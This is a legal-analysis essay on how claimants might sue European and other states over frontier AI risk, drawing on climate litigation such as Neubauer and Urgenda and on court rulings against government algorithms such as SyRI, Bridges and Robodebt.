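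Behrendt (2024) argues in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit* that the theory has a conceptual flaw. In her view, fundamental rights have no time dimension of their own. They create legal relationships between the state and individuals, and among individuals, and protection over time can arise only within those. She concludes that courts can't avoid asking whether the law can impose duties towards people who will hold rights in the future.

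This criticism could help a claimant in an AI case. If the state owes duties to future holders of rights, a court could ask directly whether the state is leaving them an acceptable world, and might not need a budget to connect their lives with today's law. But the Federal Constitutional Court held in Neubauer that people not yet born have no fundamental rights of their own (146). A claimant who relied on Behrendt would have to persuade the court to abandon that position.

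### A catastrophe that ends freedom

The simplest way to apply the theory to AI is to argue that death ends all of a person's freedom. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic that killed millions of people, or if humanity lost control of AI and died out, the loss would be more final than any of the post-2030 restrictions on freedom at issue in Neubauer. Such a loss would plainly meet the irreversibility condition, provided the claimant can show that the danger is real.

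However, the loss of freedom would come from the technology, not the state. In Neubauer, the threat to freedom came from bans that the state would have to impose. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on the theory because Germany's later climate measures would not apply to them, even though climate change endangered them too (132). An AI catastrophe threatens life, so it falls under the duty to protect, where parliament has wide discretion.

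*The German Climate Verdict, Human Rights, Paris Target, and EU Climate Law* (2023) criticises the court for this feature of the ruling, arguing that climate change itself, through failed harvests, migration and war, endangers freedom more than any later climate policy. The criticism is persuasive, because in the AI version the theory could protect someone from a future ban on laboratory equipment but not from the pathogen that made the ban necessary.

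The article also mentions an argument that the court did not answer. The state itself contributes to climate change when it licenses coal plants or pays harmful subsidies, so people could challenge its conduct as an interference with their rights. A claimant in an AI case might similarly cite public funding of a developer. That argument would cover only projects the state supports, and the leading models come from private companies abroad.

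AI has no obvious equivalent of the carbon budget either. A claimant could propose a risk budget. Suppose people agreed to accept at most a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over the century, and experts thought that the models released by 2030 carried a 0.9 percent chance of causing one. Almost none of the budget would seem to be left for later models.

But risk does not accumulate the way carbon dioxide does. If the world reaches 2031 safely, most of the earlier risk will have passed, and having taken it will not make the next model more dangerous. Only dangers that persist, such as models that anyone can copy, accumulate like emissions. So even if courts could measure the probabilities, taking a risk now would not automatically reduce people's freedom later.

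### Losing human control over institutions

The loss of control could also be gradual. Public authorities, banks and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody understood the decisions well enough to take them back. Elections would continue, but the winners would have little influence over what happened.

For this version, other articles of the Basic Law are a good replacement for Article 20a. Under Article 20(2), all state authority comes from the people, and under Article 79(3), not even a constitutional amendment can abolish that principle. Article 38(1) gives citizens the right to vote, which the court has interpreted as a right to elect a parliament with real power.

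When the court in Neubauer introduced the idea of distributing freedom over time, it cited its own decisions about voters' rights from the euro crisis (122). In one of them, a 2011 ruling on aid for Greece, it held that parliament may not take on financial commitments so large that later parliaments lose control of the budget. Citizens could complain about such commitments as voters. A claimant could argue that parliament also may not irreversibly hand over control of public decisions to software.

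The restriction would also come from the state, at least where a law authorised public bodies to use the AI systems. The euro cases required a judgment about when parliament's control would become practically meaningless, but not a carbon budget.

Irreversibility would be much harder to prove. Parliament can repeal a law that lets software decide on benefits or permits, so the claimant would have to show that officials could no longer do the work without the software. The court would probably also be cautious, since it rejected the 2011 complaint and largely let parliament judge how great a burden the country could bear.

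This version of the claim has the best legal basis of the three, but even if it succeeded, it would do little about frontier AI. It would limit what the German state hands over to AI systems, but would not require a developer to test a model. If private companies handed control of their own decisions to AI systems, the claimant would again have to rely on the duty to protect.

### Lax rules now, drastic restrictions later

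The closest parallel to Neubauer is the claim that regulating too late would force the state to restrict people's freedom. If developers publish the weights of models that can help amateurs make pathogens, nobody can recall the copies. To protect people's lives, the state might later have to monitor private computers, restrict access to laboratory equipment or require permits to use powerful hardware. The US government's request that Anthropic restrict two models shows that governments can intervene quite suddenly.

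In this scenario, the state restricts freedom, as it does in Neubauer. Publishing model weights is also irreversible, probably more so than emitting carbon dioxide, which technology might one day remove from the air.

A claimant could rely on the duty to protect life in Article 2(2) instead of Article 20a. In Neubauer, the court said that the state would have to restrict emissions partly because of its duties to protect (185, 246). The claimant could therefore argue that Article 2(2) will also oblige the state to restrict people's freedom once dangerous models are widespread.

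But the duty to protect rarely requires any particular measure. Instead of monitoring computers, the state might improve vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA and strengthen hospital networks. If those measures were enough, severe restrictions might never come. This is a serious weakness, because Kirchhof's first requirement is that a restriction is certain. With emissions, the court knew that people would have to stop emitting at some point, and the only open question was how quickly.

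The claimant would also need something like a budget. The 2022 order asks only for a roughly recognisable one, so an exact number is unnecessary. The candidates are still poor:

- **Computation.** The state could limit the total computing power used for training, but a small, efficient model may be more dangerous than a large one.
- **Published models.** Each release adds to the danger permanently, but the amount differs greatly from model to model, and nobody knows how many releases would be too many.
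- **Time.** Defences such as vaccines take years to develop, and each early release leaves less time for them. This comes closest to the court's concern about alternatives to fossil fuels, but nobody can say how much time is left.

Parliament could solve part of this problem by writing a limit on acceptable AI risk into a statute. A claimant could then compare parliament's later decisions with that limit, as the court did with the Paris goal. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), says that climate laws are still subject to the duty to make any fundamental change of direction openly. However, the court derived that duty from Article 20a. Without a similar article for AI, parliament could probably change or ignore its own limit more easily.

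The claimant would also need a suitable law to challenge. The Climate Act allowed fixed amounts of greenhouse gas emissions, but no German statute sets a permitted level of danger for AI models. The claimant would therefore have to challenge all the rules that let companies release such models, and many of those rules come from the EU.

### Strict AI rules also restrict freedom

Developers would object that regulation takes freedom away now, while the feared restrictions may never come. A licensing rule would limit their occupational freedom under Article 12 of the Basic Law. It might also limit scientific research, which Article 5(3) protects, and would keep useful tools from people who mean no harm.

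This objection is stronger for AI than for climate change. In Neubauer, people would have to give up emissions sooner or later, so the court only had to ask how to spread the burden fairly over time. With AI, a strict rule might prevent a much larger loss of freedom or might prevent nothing. Future generations might also lose out from delay, for example if an AI system would have found a cure for a common disease. Kirchhof similarly thinks climate law should not block a technology that would greatly reduce global emissions merely because developing it exceeds a national limit.

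The objection is much weaker against the kind of order the court made in Neubauer, which required parliament to plan. A German AI claimant could seek a similar order requiring parliament to decide in advance what the state will do if tests show that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, who will decide, and how quickly developers must respond. This would restrict very little today. It would give companies time to prepare and make it less likely that a government has to improvise severe restrictions in an emergency.

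Such a claim would probably still fail under the 2022 order because AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. It would have a better chance if the court accepted a less exact standard in the biodiversity case, or if parliament first set its own limit on AI risk.

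## Who can sue, by which procedure, and for what

An AI claim could reach a European court by at least five routes, which differ in who can sue. A foundation can sue on behalf of the whole population in the Netherlands but could not bring the same claim in Germany, although any of its members might. The route also determines whether the claimant can challenge a government's failure to act or must wait for a law to challenge.

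### The Dutch collective action

Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code allows a foundation or association to sue to protect the similar interests of other people. WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, notes that these interests may be general or idealistic as well as financial, and that the defendant may be the government. Urgenda relied on this article, and the foundation in the specimen claim would too. The foundation could challenge an act or an omission, and it would face no short deadline as long as the state's failure continued.

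The procedure has become harder since Urgenda. A reform that took effect on 1 January 2020 let organisations claim damages for large groups and added safeguards against abuse, some of which also apply to claims that seek no money. According to the Directie Wetgeving en Juridische Zaken (2025), the ministry's legislation department, the reform began requiring organisations to be representative.

A foundation suing over AI today would first have to try to settle the matter with the state. It would then enter its summons in a public register, and other organisations would have at least three months to come forward. According to WODC, the court then checks, before considering the merits, whether the foundation meets the conditions of Article 3:305a, whether a collective claim is more efficient and effective than separate ones, and whether the claim is plainly unsound.

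Representativeness is probably the most awkward condition. Judges can exempt idealistic claims from several of the reform's governance rules, but not from this one. Many Dutch residents use AI and may not want stricter rules, so the state could ask whom the foundation represents. The foundation could answer that it protects an interest in staying alive, which opponents of regulation share.

Bureau Clara Wichmann's *De Obstakels van de WAMCA voor Ideele Acties* (2024), a report by organisations that bring such cases, warns that judges may confuse this condition with the older requirement that the interests be similar, and so apply a stricter test than the law intends. It also finds that judges differ considerably in how they check admissibility in urgent proceedings. This matters for AI because a foundation that wants to stop the release of a particular model has only weeks to act.

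Dutch politicians may tighten the rules further. In 2023 a majority of the lower house asked the government to explore stricter requirements for idealistic organisations. The next coalition promised in its agreement to examine the idea, and Smitskam (2025), in *Vragen van het lid Smitskam (PVV)*, asked the government what it had done about it. The ministry brought forward its evaluation of the 2020 reform and commissioned a comparison with neighbouring countries. A stricter rule would hurt a new AI foundation more than Greenpeace, which can point to many supporters.

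### The German constitutional complaint

A constitutional complaint against a statute is admissible only if the statute affects the complainant personally, presently and directly. Neubauer makes this requirement less of a problem for an AI claim, which would otherwise look inadmissible because a catastrophe would affect everybody and has not happened.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that a complainant can be personally affected even if very many other people are affected just as much (paragraph 110). The EU's own courts take the opposite view. The German court also held that a statute can presently affect someone if it creates a serious risk of later harm, at least when nobody could then reverse the course of events (108). The effect is direct if the later harm is irreversibly built into today's law (133). A provision that only empowers the government to make rules in the future does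 not qualify (111).

A complainant in an AI case can use all of this, but has to show irreversibility. That argument works fairly well for models with published weights, and less well for models that a company can switch off.

In Neubauer, the court dismissed a complaint that two environmental associations brought as "advocates of nature", because German law makes no provision for this (136). The associations could in principle have complained of violations of their own freedom. But according to the full German text, they referred only abstractly to property and occupational freedom and did not say which restrictions they expected (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 128).

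German campaigners therefore recruit individuals. *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* (Kirchner, 2026) reports that four young tenants joined Deutsche Umwelthilfe this autumn in challenging a new law on heating systems. Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024) describes a climate complaint with more than 54,000 co-complainants. That number may impress politicians, but the court needs only one person with an admissible complaint.

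### Total inaction and an inadequate law

The first Neubauer complaint reached the Bundesverfassungsgericht in 2018, before Germany had a climate law, and challenged the state's failure to act. Parliament then passed the Climate Act, and the complainants had to redirect their complaint against it. The court explained that a complainant can normally challenge an omission only if parliament has done nothing. Once a statute exists, the complainant must challenge the statute, even if the objection is that it protects people too little (95).

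A complaint against a statute must be filed within one year of the statute taking effect, while a complaint against total inaction can be filed at any time as long as the inaction lasts.

The court said the rule applies only if the alleged omission falls within the area that the existing statute is meant to cover, which could help complainants in AI cases. If a German law regulated models on the market but not models that companies use internally, a complainant might still challenge the lack of rules for internal models as an omission. The triage complaint succeeded against a gap of this kind.

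One year is short for AI, because a law might protect people adequately when it takes effect but be outdated eighteen months later. The complainant would then have to argue that parliament has breached its duty to improve the law. The court examined such an argument in a 1981 case about aircraft noise. It said it would find a breach only if the failure was evident, and rejected the complaint.

Climate groups have adapted to these rules by challenging statutes quickly. On 30 November 2026, BUND and others who had taken part in the 2021 case returned to the court. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026) reports that they are challenging three specific laws.

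### The ordinary courts come first

Under the subsidiarity rule, a complainant must first try every reasonable remedy in the ordinary courts. The rule did not bar the Neubauer complaints, because no ordinary court can strike down a federal statute and the case raised only constitutional questions, which an earlier trial would not have helped clarify (138 to 140).

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2025), an order declining to hear a case, concerned a different kind of claim, one against the government over its climate programme of October 2023. The complainants argued that the programme fell short of the statutory targets and so violated their future freedom. They also pointed out that it was unclear whether the administrative courts would hear them, since the Climate Act expressly creates no rights that individuals can enforce.

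The court replied that the complainants had to try the ordinary remedies first. A complainant may skip an ordinary remedy only if it is obviously inadmissible, or so doubtful that nobody could reasonably be expected to try it. Open legal questions are for the ordinary courts to answer. The exception for purely constitutional questions covers statutes, not government programmes, and this case also involved a factual dispute about the size of the emissions gap.

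The court may decide early if a case has general importance or if delay would cause serious and unavoidable harm. It refused here, partly because the complainants had not pressed for a quick decision. They had joined a suit in the administrative court, withdrawn at the hearing, sued again, and then agreed to wait for the outcome of another case.

The most promising German claim for AI claimants is that the government has not properly studied the danger. Because this claim is against the government, it would have to start in the administrative courts and might take years to reach the Constitutional Court. Recognised environmental associations have a special right to sue in the administrative courts, but AI groups do not.

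Companies fail on subsidiarity too. The Bundesverfassungsgericht turned away 22 firms for this reason in its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2024) on a cooling-off period for loan insurance. In another *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2025), it declined to hear a peat company's challenge to a ban on peat extraction because the company had not adequately explained how the ban affected it directly or why it could not go to an ordinary court first.

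### France: suing for a wrongful failure to act

French administrative courts can hold the state liable for *carence fautive*, a wrongful failure to act. The claimant first asks the government for compensation or for action. If the government refuses, or stays silent for two months, the claimant then has two months to sue. Both individuals and associations can bring the claim. Four associations did so over climate change, and in 2021 a Paris court found the state at fault.

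In 2004, in a case closer to AI, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held the state liable for workers who had fallen ill from asbestos. Private employers had exposed them to it, but the authorities knew that asbestos was dangerous and had commissioned no research into the risk before 1977. The court said the authorities responsible for workplace safety must keep themselves informed about dangers and take suitable measures in light of current science. A claimant could make much the same argument about frontier AI.

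Liability is hard to establish for AI because it requires damage. The asbestos workers were ill or dead, and the climate associations could rely on a Civil Code provision on harm to ecosystems, which does not cover AI. An AI claimant would have to show an injury that has already happened, perhaps from an AI-aided attack on a hospital, or ask for symbolic compensation for harm to the cause an association defends.

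French judges also avoid making policy. In 2023 the Conseil d'État accepted that discriminatory police checks were more than isolated incidents, but it dismissed a group action by Amnesty International and others because the measures they wanted would have redefined public policy. French courts also don't review a government's refusal to put a bill before parliament, so the claimant needs to request something the government could do by decree.

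### Britain: no claim for a missing act of Parliament

A claimant in England and Wales would use judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The claimant needs a sufficient interest in the matter, and courts usually accept that serious campaign groups have one. The claimant must also file promptly and within three months. A judge first decides whether the case is arguable enough to proceed.

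The Human Rights Act 1998 seems to allow claims like Urgenda's, but not over a failure to legislate. It makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate a Convention right, including by failing to act. Section 6(6), however, excludes a failure to introduce a bill in Parliament or to pass one, and Parliament itself is not a public authority under the Act. Nor can a court issue a declaration of incompatibility about a statute that does not exist. These rules protect the principle that Parliament alone decides whether to legislate.

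A British claimant therefore could not sue over the absence of an AI act, but could still challenge a minister or regulator for not using a relevant power they already have. Only a victim can rely on the Human Rights Act, so a campaign group would need individual claimants, who have one year to bring a claim.

### Strasbourg

Someone who has lost in the national courts has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The British exclusion does not apply there, because the Convention binds the state as a whole, including its parliament.

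Standing is the main difficulty. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights let the association proceed but rejected the four individual applicants because climate change did not affect them intensely enough. It granted the association standing because of special features of climate change, such as the burdens it places on later generations. An AI foundation would have to persuade the court to extend this reasoning to AI. Otherwise, it would need individual applicants at unusually high risk, and it is difficult to say who they would be.

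### Why a target makes a government easier to sue

The Canadian case *Mathur v. Ontario* shows most clearly why a government that has acted can be more vulnerable to a lawsuit than one that has not. In 2018 Ontario passed the Cap and Trade Cancellation Act. Law360 Canada's *Ontario Court of Appeal orders new hearing for youth-driven climate constitutional challenge* reports that the act repealed the province's earlier climate law but required the government to set new targets. The government chose to cut emissions to 30 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. Seven young people argued that this target was so weak that it violated their rights to life, security and equality under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

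The first judge accepted much of the claimants' evidence but dismissed the case in 2023. In her view, they were claiming a positive right to have Ontario adopt a better target, and Canadian courts are reluctant to recognise positive rights.

On 17 October 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed. "This is not a positive rights case," it wrote, in a passage quoted in a comment on the ruling by Olszynski, Koshan and colleagues. Ontario had voluntarily taken on a statutory duty to fight climate change and to produce a plan and a target, so the plan and target had to comply with the Charter. The court sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the target complied.

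A lawyer interviewed in Mondaq's *Ontario Court of Appeal overturns dismissal of human rights climate case* reads the ruling as preserving the distinction between positive and negative rights. That seems correct, and it means the young people could not have used this argument if Ontario had repealed the old law without replacing it. A government can therefore avoid such a suit by making no commitment or by repealing the one it made.

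British climate cases show the same pattern. In 2021 the High Court refused to let the charity Plan B Earth and several young people argue that the government's climate policy as a whole violated the European Convention on Human Rights. But Friends of the Earth and other groups won twice, in 2022 and 2024, because the government's plans did not meet the requirements of the Climate Change Act 2008.

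In an AI case, a claimant in Canada or Britain should therefore look for a statute that commits the state to act, such as by assessing the risks of frontier models or publishing a plan to reduce them. Campaigners might achieve more by first lobbying for a modest duty of that kind than by suing because none exists.

In the Netherlands and Germany a claimant can start a case without a statute, as Urgenda did, but a statute helps because judges can see from it what the state itself thought necessary. Neubauer could hardly have succeeded without the numbers in the Climate Act.

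### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who can file | Against what | Deadline | What the claimant must show | What the claimant can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch collective action | Representative foundation or association | Act or omission of the state | No short deadline while the failure continues | Similar interests and a breach of a duty owed to residents | Declaration or an order to reach a result |
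| German constitutional complaint | Person whose own rights are affected | Statute, or total inaction by parliament | One year for a statute | Personal, present and direct effect; no reasonable remedy elsewhere | Finding that the law is unconstitutional, with a deadline to correct it |
| French action for wrongful failure to act | Individual or association | Failure by the government | Two months after a refusal | Fault, damage and a causal link | Compensation and an order to end the fault |
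| British judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest; only victims under the Human Rights Act | Unlawful act or omission, except a failure to legislate | Three months; one year under the Human Rights Act | An arguable case, then a breach of law | Declaration, or an order to decide again or perform a duty |
| Application to Strasbourg | Victim; associations in climate cases | Act or omission of the state | Four months after the last national decision | Use of all national remedies and a violation of the Convention | Finding of a violation and compensation |

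### What a case costs

The German Constitutional Court charges no fee, except up to 2,600 euros for an abusive complaint, and a complainant who loses does not pay the government's lawyers. The main expense is preparing the case. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte needs its 50,000 euros for years of research and drafting, finding suitable complainants, and informing the public. It had to give up several promising cases in 2026 because it lacked time and money. An AI complaint would probably cost more because it would need technical experts.

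Complainants can recover part of their expenses. In Neubauer the state had to reimburse half of the successful complainants' necessary expenses. It also had to pay a quarter of the expenses of the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, although the court found no violation of their rights.

In the Netherlands, the loser pays the winner's costs on a fixed scale that is usually far below the actual bill. Britain is riskier because a losing claimant normally pays much of the government's costs. In environmental cases, the rules cap this at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. A claim about AI-aided cyberattacks would not qualify. The claimant could ask the court for an order limiting costs, but only after a judge has allowed the case to proceed.

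### One German complaint from filing to decision

Suppose a German statute on the supervision of AI models takes effect on 1 March 2027 and doesn't require independent tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A woman in Kiel who needs dialysis three times a week fears that an AI-aided attack will shut down her hospital.

1. She has until the end of February 2028 to file. If she misses the date, the complaint is over. If it looks obviously inadmissible, court staff may write to tell her so, and the judges will see it only if she insists.
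2. She must attack the right thing. If she complains that parliament "does nothing about AI", the court will answer that parliament has passed a statute.
3. The court checks whether EU law leaves Germany any choice. Neubauer passed this test because EU law did not fully determine the Climate Act (141). An AI statute that only carries out binding EU rules might fail it.
4. She has to be affected personally, presently and directly. Her dependence on a machine in a hospital helps, even though the law does not require her to be in more danger than others. The state will say that her fear depends on a crime nobody has committed yet.
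5. She must explain in detail how an attack could happen and why all the relevant laws together protect her too little. Many complaints fail here, as the one about IT vulnerabilities did. In Neubauer the court refused even to consider some objections because the complainants had argued them too briefly (107).
6. She must show that no other court could help. In its complaint about the climate programme, Deutsche Umwelthilfe begins its discussion of personal effect on page 48 and is still discussing subsidiarity on page 57. If she really wants the government to run tests, the court will send her to the administrative courts.
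7. Three judges decide whether to accept the case. If they all agree, they can refuse without giving full reasons. Kurz and Eickstädt (2026), in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, report that 4,722 complaints arrived in 2025 and that the court accepts only a small share.
8. If hers is among them, the court invites parliament, the government and outside experts to comment. In climate cases it can turn to the Expertenrat für Klimafragen, a council that the Climate Act created. No German council has a comparable role for frontier AI, so she would depend more on the experts the judges happen to choose.
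9. Parliament may change the law while she waits. A complaint against police data analysis in North Rhine-Westphalia, filed in 2022, ended this way in 2026, as Franziska Görlitz of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told Kurz and Eickstädt. That may count as a political success, but the complainant gets no ruling. If the new law is also too weak, she has to start again.
10. Eight judges finally decide whether parliament breached its duty to protect her, and they give parliament wide discretion. If she wins, they will probably declare the statute incompatible with the Basic Law and set a deadline for a new one.

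Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) calculates that Neubauer took from November 2018 to 29 April 2021, or more than four years including the time parliament was given to correct the law. The court took until 2023 to decide two complaints about police data analysis filed in 2018 and 2019. If the woman in Kiel files on the last possible day, she can expect a judgment between the second half of 2030 and about 2033. She could ask for a temporary order in the meantime, but the court rarely grants one and would be very unlikely to impose a testing rule that parliament had left out.

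## Court rulings against governments' own algorithms

Courts have stopped or restricted several automated systems, all belonging to governments. Claimants won cases in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain, Slovakia and Germany between 2019 and 2023, and Colombia's Constitutional Court has since ruled on official uses of AI. The cases show how judges deal with technology they cannot fully inspect, as they would have to in a suit over frontier AI. They support the rest of such a suit much less, because the claimants objected to something the state itself was doing.

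### Five systems

**Welfare fraud in the Netherlands.** On 5 February 2020, less than seven weeks after the final Urgenda judgment, the Hague District Court, which had first heard Urgenda, ruled on a system called SyRI. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI linked government files on people's work, housing, taxes, benefits and much else. The system gave points for each sign of possible fraud. If someone's total passed a threshold, the authorities could file a report marking them as worth investigating. They could keep the report for two years and did not have to tell the person about it.

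Several civil society organisations sued under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud can justify intruding on private life, but found SyRI too opaque because nobody outside the government could check how it selected people, or whether it linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The authorities had used it only in what they called problem districts. The court ruled that the SyRI provisions did not bind the successful organisations or the people they represented, and the state did not appeal.

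**Facial recognition in Wales.** South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people. In about 50 deployments, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police's use of facial recognition violated Article 8 because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anybody (paragraph 124). The police had also breached a statutory equality duty by never checking the software for racial or sexual bias. The court granted Bridges only a declaration,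 which both sides had agreed was enough (paragraph 210).

**Tax inspections in Slovakia.** Slovak shops send every till receipt to the tax authority in real time. The authority combined these receipts with other data to score businesses by risk and decide which ones to inspect. Thirty-three members of parliament challenged the law on receipts. In *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021), the Constitutional Court held that the authority could collect the sellers' data but that no statute allowed it to score anyone automatically.

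The court's formal order strikes down only a provision about identifying buyers. The ban on scoring comes from how the court interpreted the rest of the law (147).

**Police data analysis in Germany.** The state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017. The program links previously separate police databases, and officers used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg passed a law similar to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

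In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the provisions of the Hesse and Hamburg laws that let police search for signs of future crimes. It found that they violated informational self-determination, the right to control the use of one's personal data. The provisions barely limited the data or methods the police could use, and did not require an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life. The court declared the Hamburg provision void but let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

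From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used tax records to claim back welfare payments. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year without claiming benefits, then live on benefits for the second half. The system would spread her income evenly over all 26 fortnights, assume she had earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, and demand money back.

Robodebt was unlawful because average income does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove a debt under the social security legislation. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a group action, with A$112 million in compensation on top of about A$1.7 billion in debts that the government cancelled or repaid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

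### Judging a system without seeing inside it

These courts used expert evidence to understand roughly what a system did, and then decided a legal question that did not depend on the details, so none of them had to resolve a difficult technical dispute.

In Bridges, a witness for the manufacturer said that the images used to train the software covered men and women about equally and included many ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Dr Jain, the claimant's expert, replied that without those images he could not tell whether the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said it was not its role to choose between the two (199). It was enough that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, either themselves or through an independent check.

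The German judges heard data protection officials and a speaker for the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, but decided the case mainly on the wording of the laws. The Slovak court did not know how the scoring system worked and said it did not need to, because the lack of a legal basis was enough to decide the case (130).

In the SyRI case, the government said the system was a simple decision tree. It refused to disclose the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court therefore could not check the government's description (6.49), and this counted heavily against the state, which had to justify the intrusion. But the court accepted ministers' assurances that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, and it refused to order the state to disclose the models (6.115). A state can thus lose a case because of its secrecy without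 the claimants ever learning how the system works.

Plaintiffs in frontier AI cases should therefore ask courts to consider whether anyone independent has tested the models, rather than to decide how dangerous the models are. In the specimen claim, a Dutch foundation takes this approach by asking for independent assessment before release.

The rulings on secrecy are harder to apply to frontier AI. In the SyRI case the state knew how its system worked and chose not to say, whereas a government that has never seen inside a foreign company's model is not hiding anything. Bridges helps claimants because the police also lacked the information and still lost. The court thought the manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the police from a duty they could not delegate.

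However, that duty came from the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to consider discrimination in their own work. The claimant in a frontier AI case would have to find a similar duty that requires the government to investigate private companies. The French asbestos judgment is a better precedent for such a duty because it concerned private employers.

### Limits set in advance

The German and Slovak courts both wanted parliament to decide, before the authorities use a system, what the system may do.

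In Germany, parliament must itself set the basic limits on data and methods. It can leave some details to the authorities, which must then publish the more detailed rules. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court assessed the laws on the basis that they would have permitted unlimited analysis, including self-learning systems that predict how dangerous a person is. The court explained that it did not matter that the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available.

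The Slovak judges wrote that a "silent law" cannot justify automated assessment, and that such assessment needs a public debate in parliament rather than a manager's decision (123). They also described the supervision they expected (136 to 139):

- Independent bodies must check a system both before and after the authorities start using it, and more complex systems need deeper checks.
- Officials must know the system's weak spots.
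- Someone must have the power to order corrections and, in extreme cases, to stop the system.

husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* highlights the court's reason for this: individuals cannot be expected to keep correcting systematic errors through their own cases. That reasoning fits frontier AI well, since no user can find out alone whether a model would help someone attack a power grid.

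A ruling that demands a better law does not necessarily reduce the use of the technology. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state laws on police data analysis since the 2023 judgment. He notes that the German court has rarely rejected a surveillance method outright. In nearly three dozen earlier decisions about the security agencies' use of information, it asked legislators to improve the law instead. By September 2026, two of the new laws faced constitutional complaints.

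In November, *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* (Buchheim and Harnisch, 2026) criticised a reform of the intelligence services that the German parliament had just passed. It argues that the reform gives the services new AI powers and treats a sense of urgency as a reason to ignore many established safeguards. The complaints may let the court say more about AI. In 2023 the court left open whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems, because the complainants had not argued the point sufficiently.

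### What the law's silence means

The main difficulty for a frontier AI claimant is that a public authority needs a law allowing it to interfere with people's rights, while a company may do whatever the law does not forbid. When the Slovak court found no law allowing the tax authority to score businesses, the authority was no longer entitled to do so. But if no law covers the testing of frontier models, developers can release them untested.

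This difference affects what a court can do for the claimant. A judge can end an unlawful state program by removing its legal basis, as the German court did in Hamburg, without designing anything. Striking down an inadequate AI law would leave developers with fewer duties than before. To help the claimant, the court would instead have to make the legislature write a better law, and it would then face the problem of choosing a standard, which the court in Urgenda solved by ordering a percentage cut in emissions.

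The difference also affects the burden of proof. Once the claimants had shown that SyRI intruded on private life, the state had to justify the intrusion. Someone who claims that the state does too little to protect people from AI developers has to prove both that the state has a duty to protect them and that it breached that duty.

Even people whom a government has harmed directly can struggle to prove that it owed them a duty of care. The judge who approved the 2021 Robodebt settlement saw a real risk that the group would have lost on this point, although the government had sent the debt demands. A claimant who fears what an independent company might do has a less direct connection to the government.

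### When the state uses a frontier model

Plaintiffs could narrow the gap by suing over the state's own use of frontier models. In a case about Britain's retention of DNA profiles and fingerprints, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to balance the technology's benefits against people's rights. The Hague District Court applied this responsibility to SyRI even though the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer (6.84), so it could also cover a ministry that only buys a model.

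Suppose a Dutch public hospital lets a frontier model manage the computers that control its equipment. Patients could argue that the hospital must find out whether the model can be tricked into shutting the equipment down, even if the supplier wants to keep its technology secret. A Slovak Constitutional Court ruling would support them on secrecy, since the court held that trade secrets and intellectual property cannot prevent effective access to the necessary information when the state uses an outside supplier (135). If the hospital had no test results, a judge could order it to stop using the model until it had them.

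States can insist on such checks. According to Euro Security, Bavaria's interior minister promised in 2023 to inform the state parliament about a Fraunhofer research institute's review of the source code of a new police analysis system. Reviewing source code would not be enough for a frontier model, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its training. The state would need to test the model itself.

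This argument is legally strong and could have some effect beyond the government. A developer that wants public contracts would have to allow independent tests, and if it sold the same model to private customers, the results would be useful to everyone.

But the state could comply by not buying the model. Private users could still buy it, and a criminal could still use it to attack the hospital. The argument therefore protects patients well from the hospital's own use of a model, but gives them almost no protection from such attacks.

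### Must legislation keep pace with technology?

A more ambitious argument is that the algorithm cases oblige parliament to keep the law up to date with technology in general. The German judges considered police software that did not exist yet. The Hague court said that rapid technical development makes data protection more important and gives the legislature a special responsibility (6.85). It seems odd to require parliament to anticipate software that might invade someone's privacy but let it wait to regulate models that might help to kill people.

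The moral point is good, but the legal argument doesn't follow from these rulings. The German court looked ahead because parliament had given the police a broad power that needed limits. The Hague court likewise tied the legislature's responsibility to the use of an instrument such as SyRI. Parliament has not given AI developers any comparable power over citizens.

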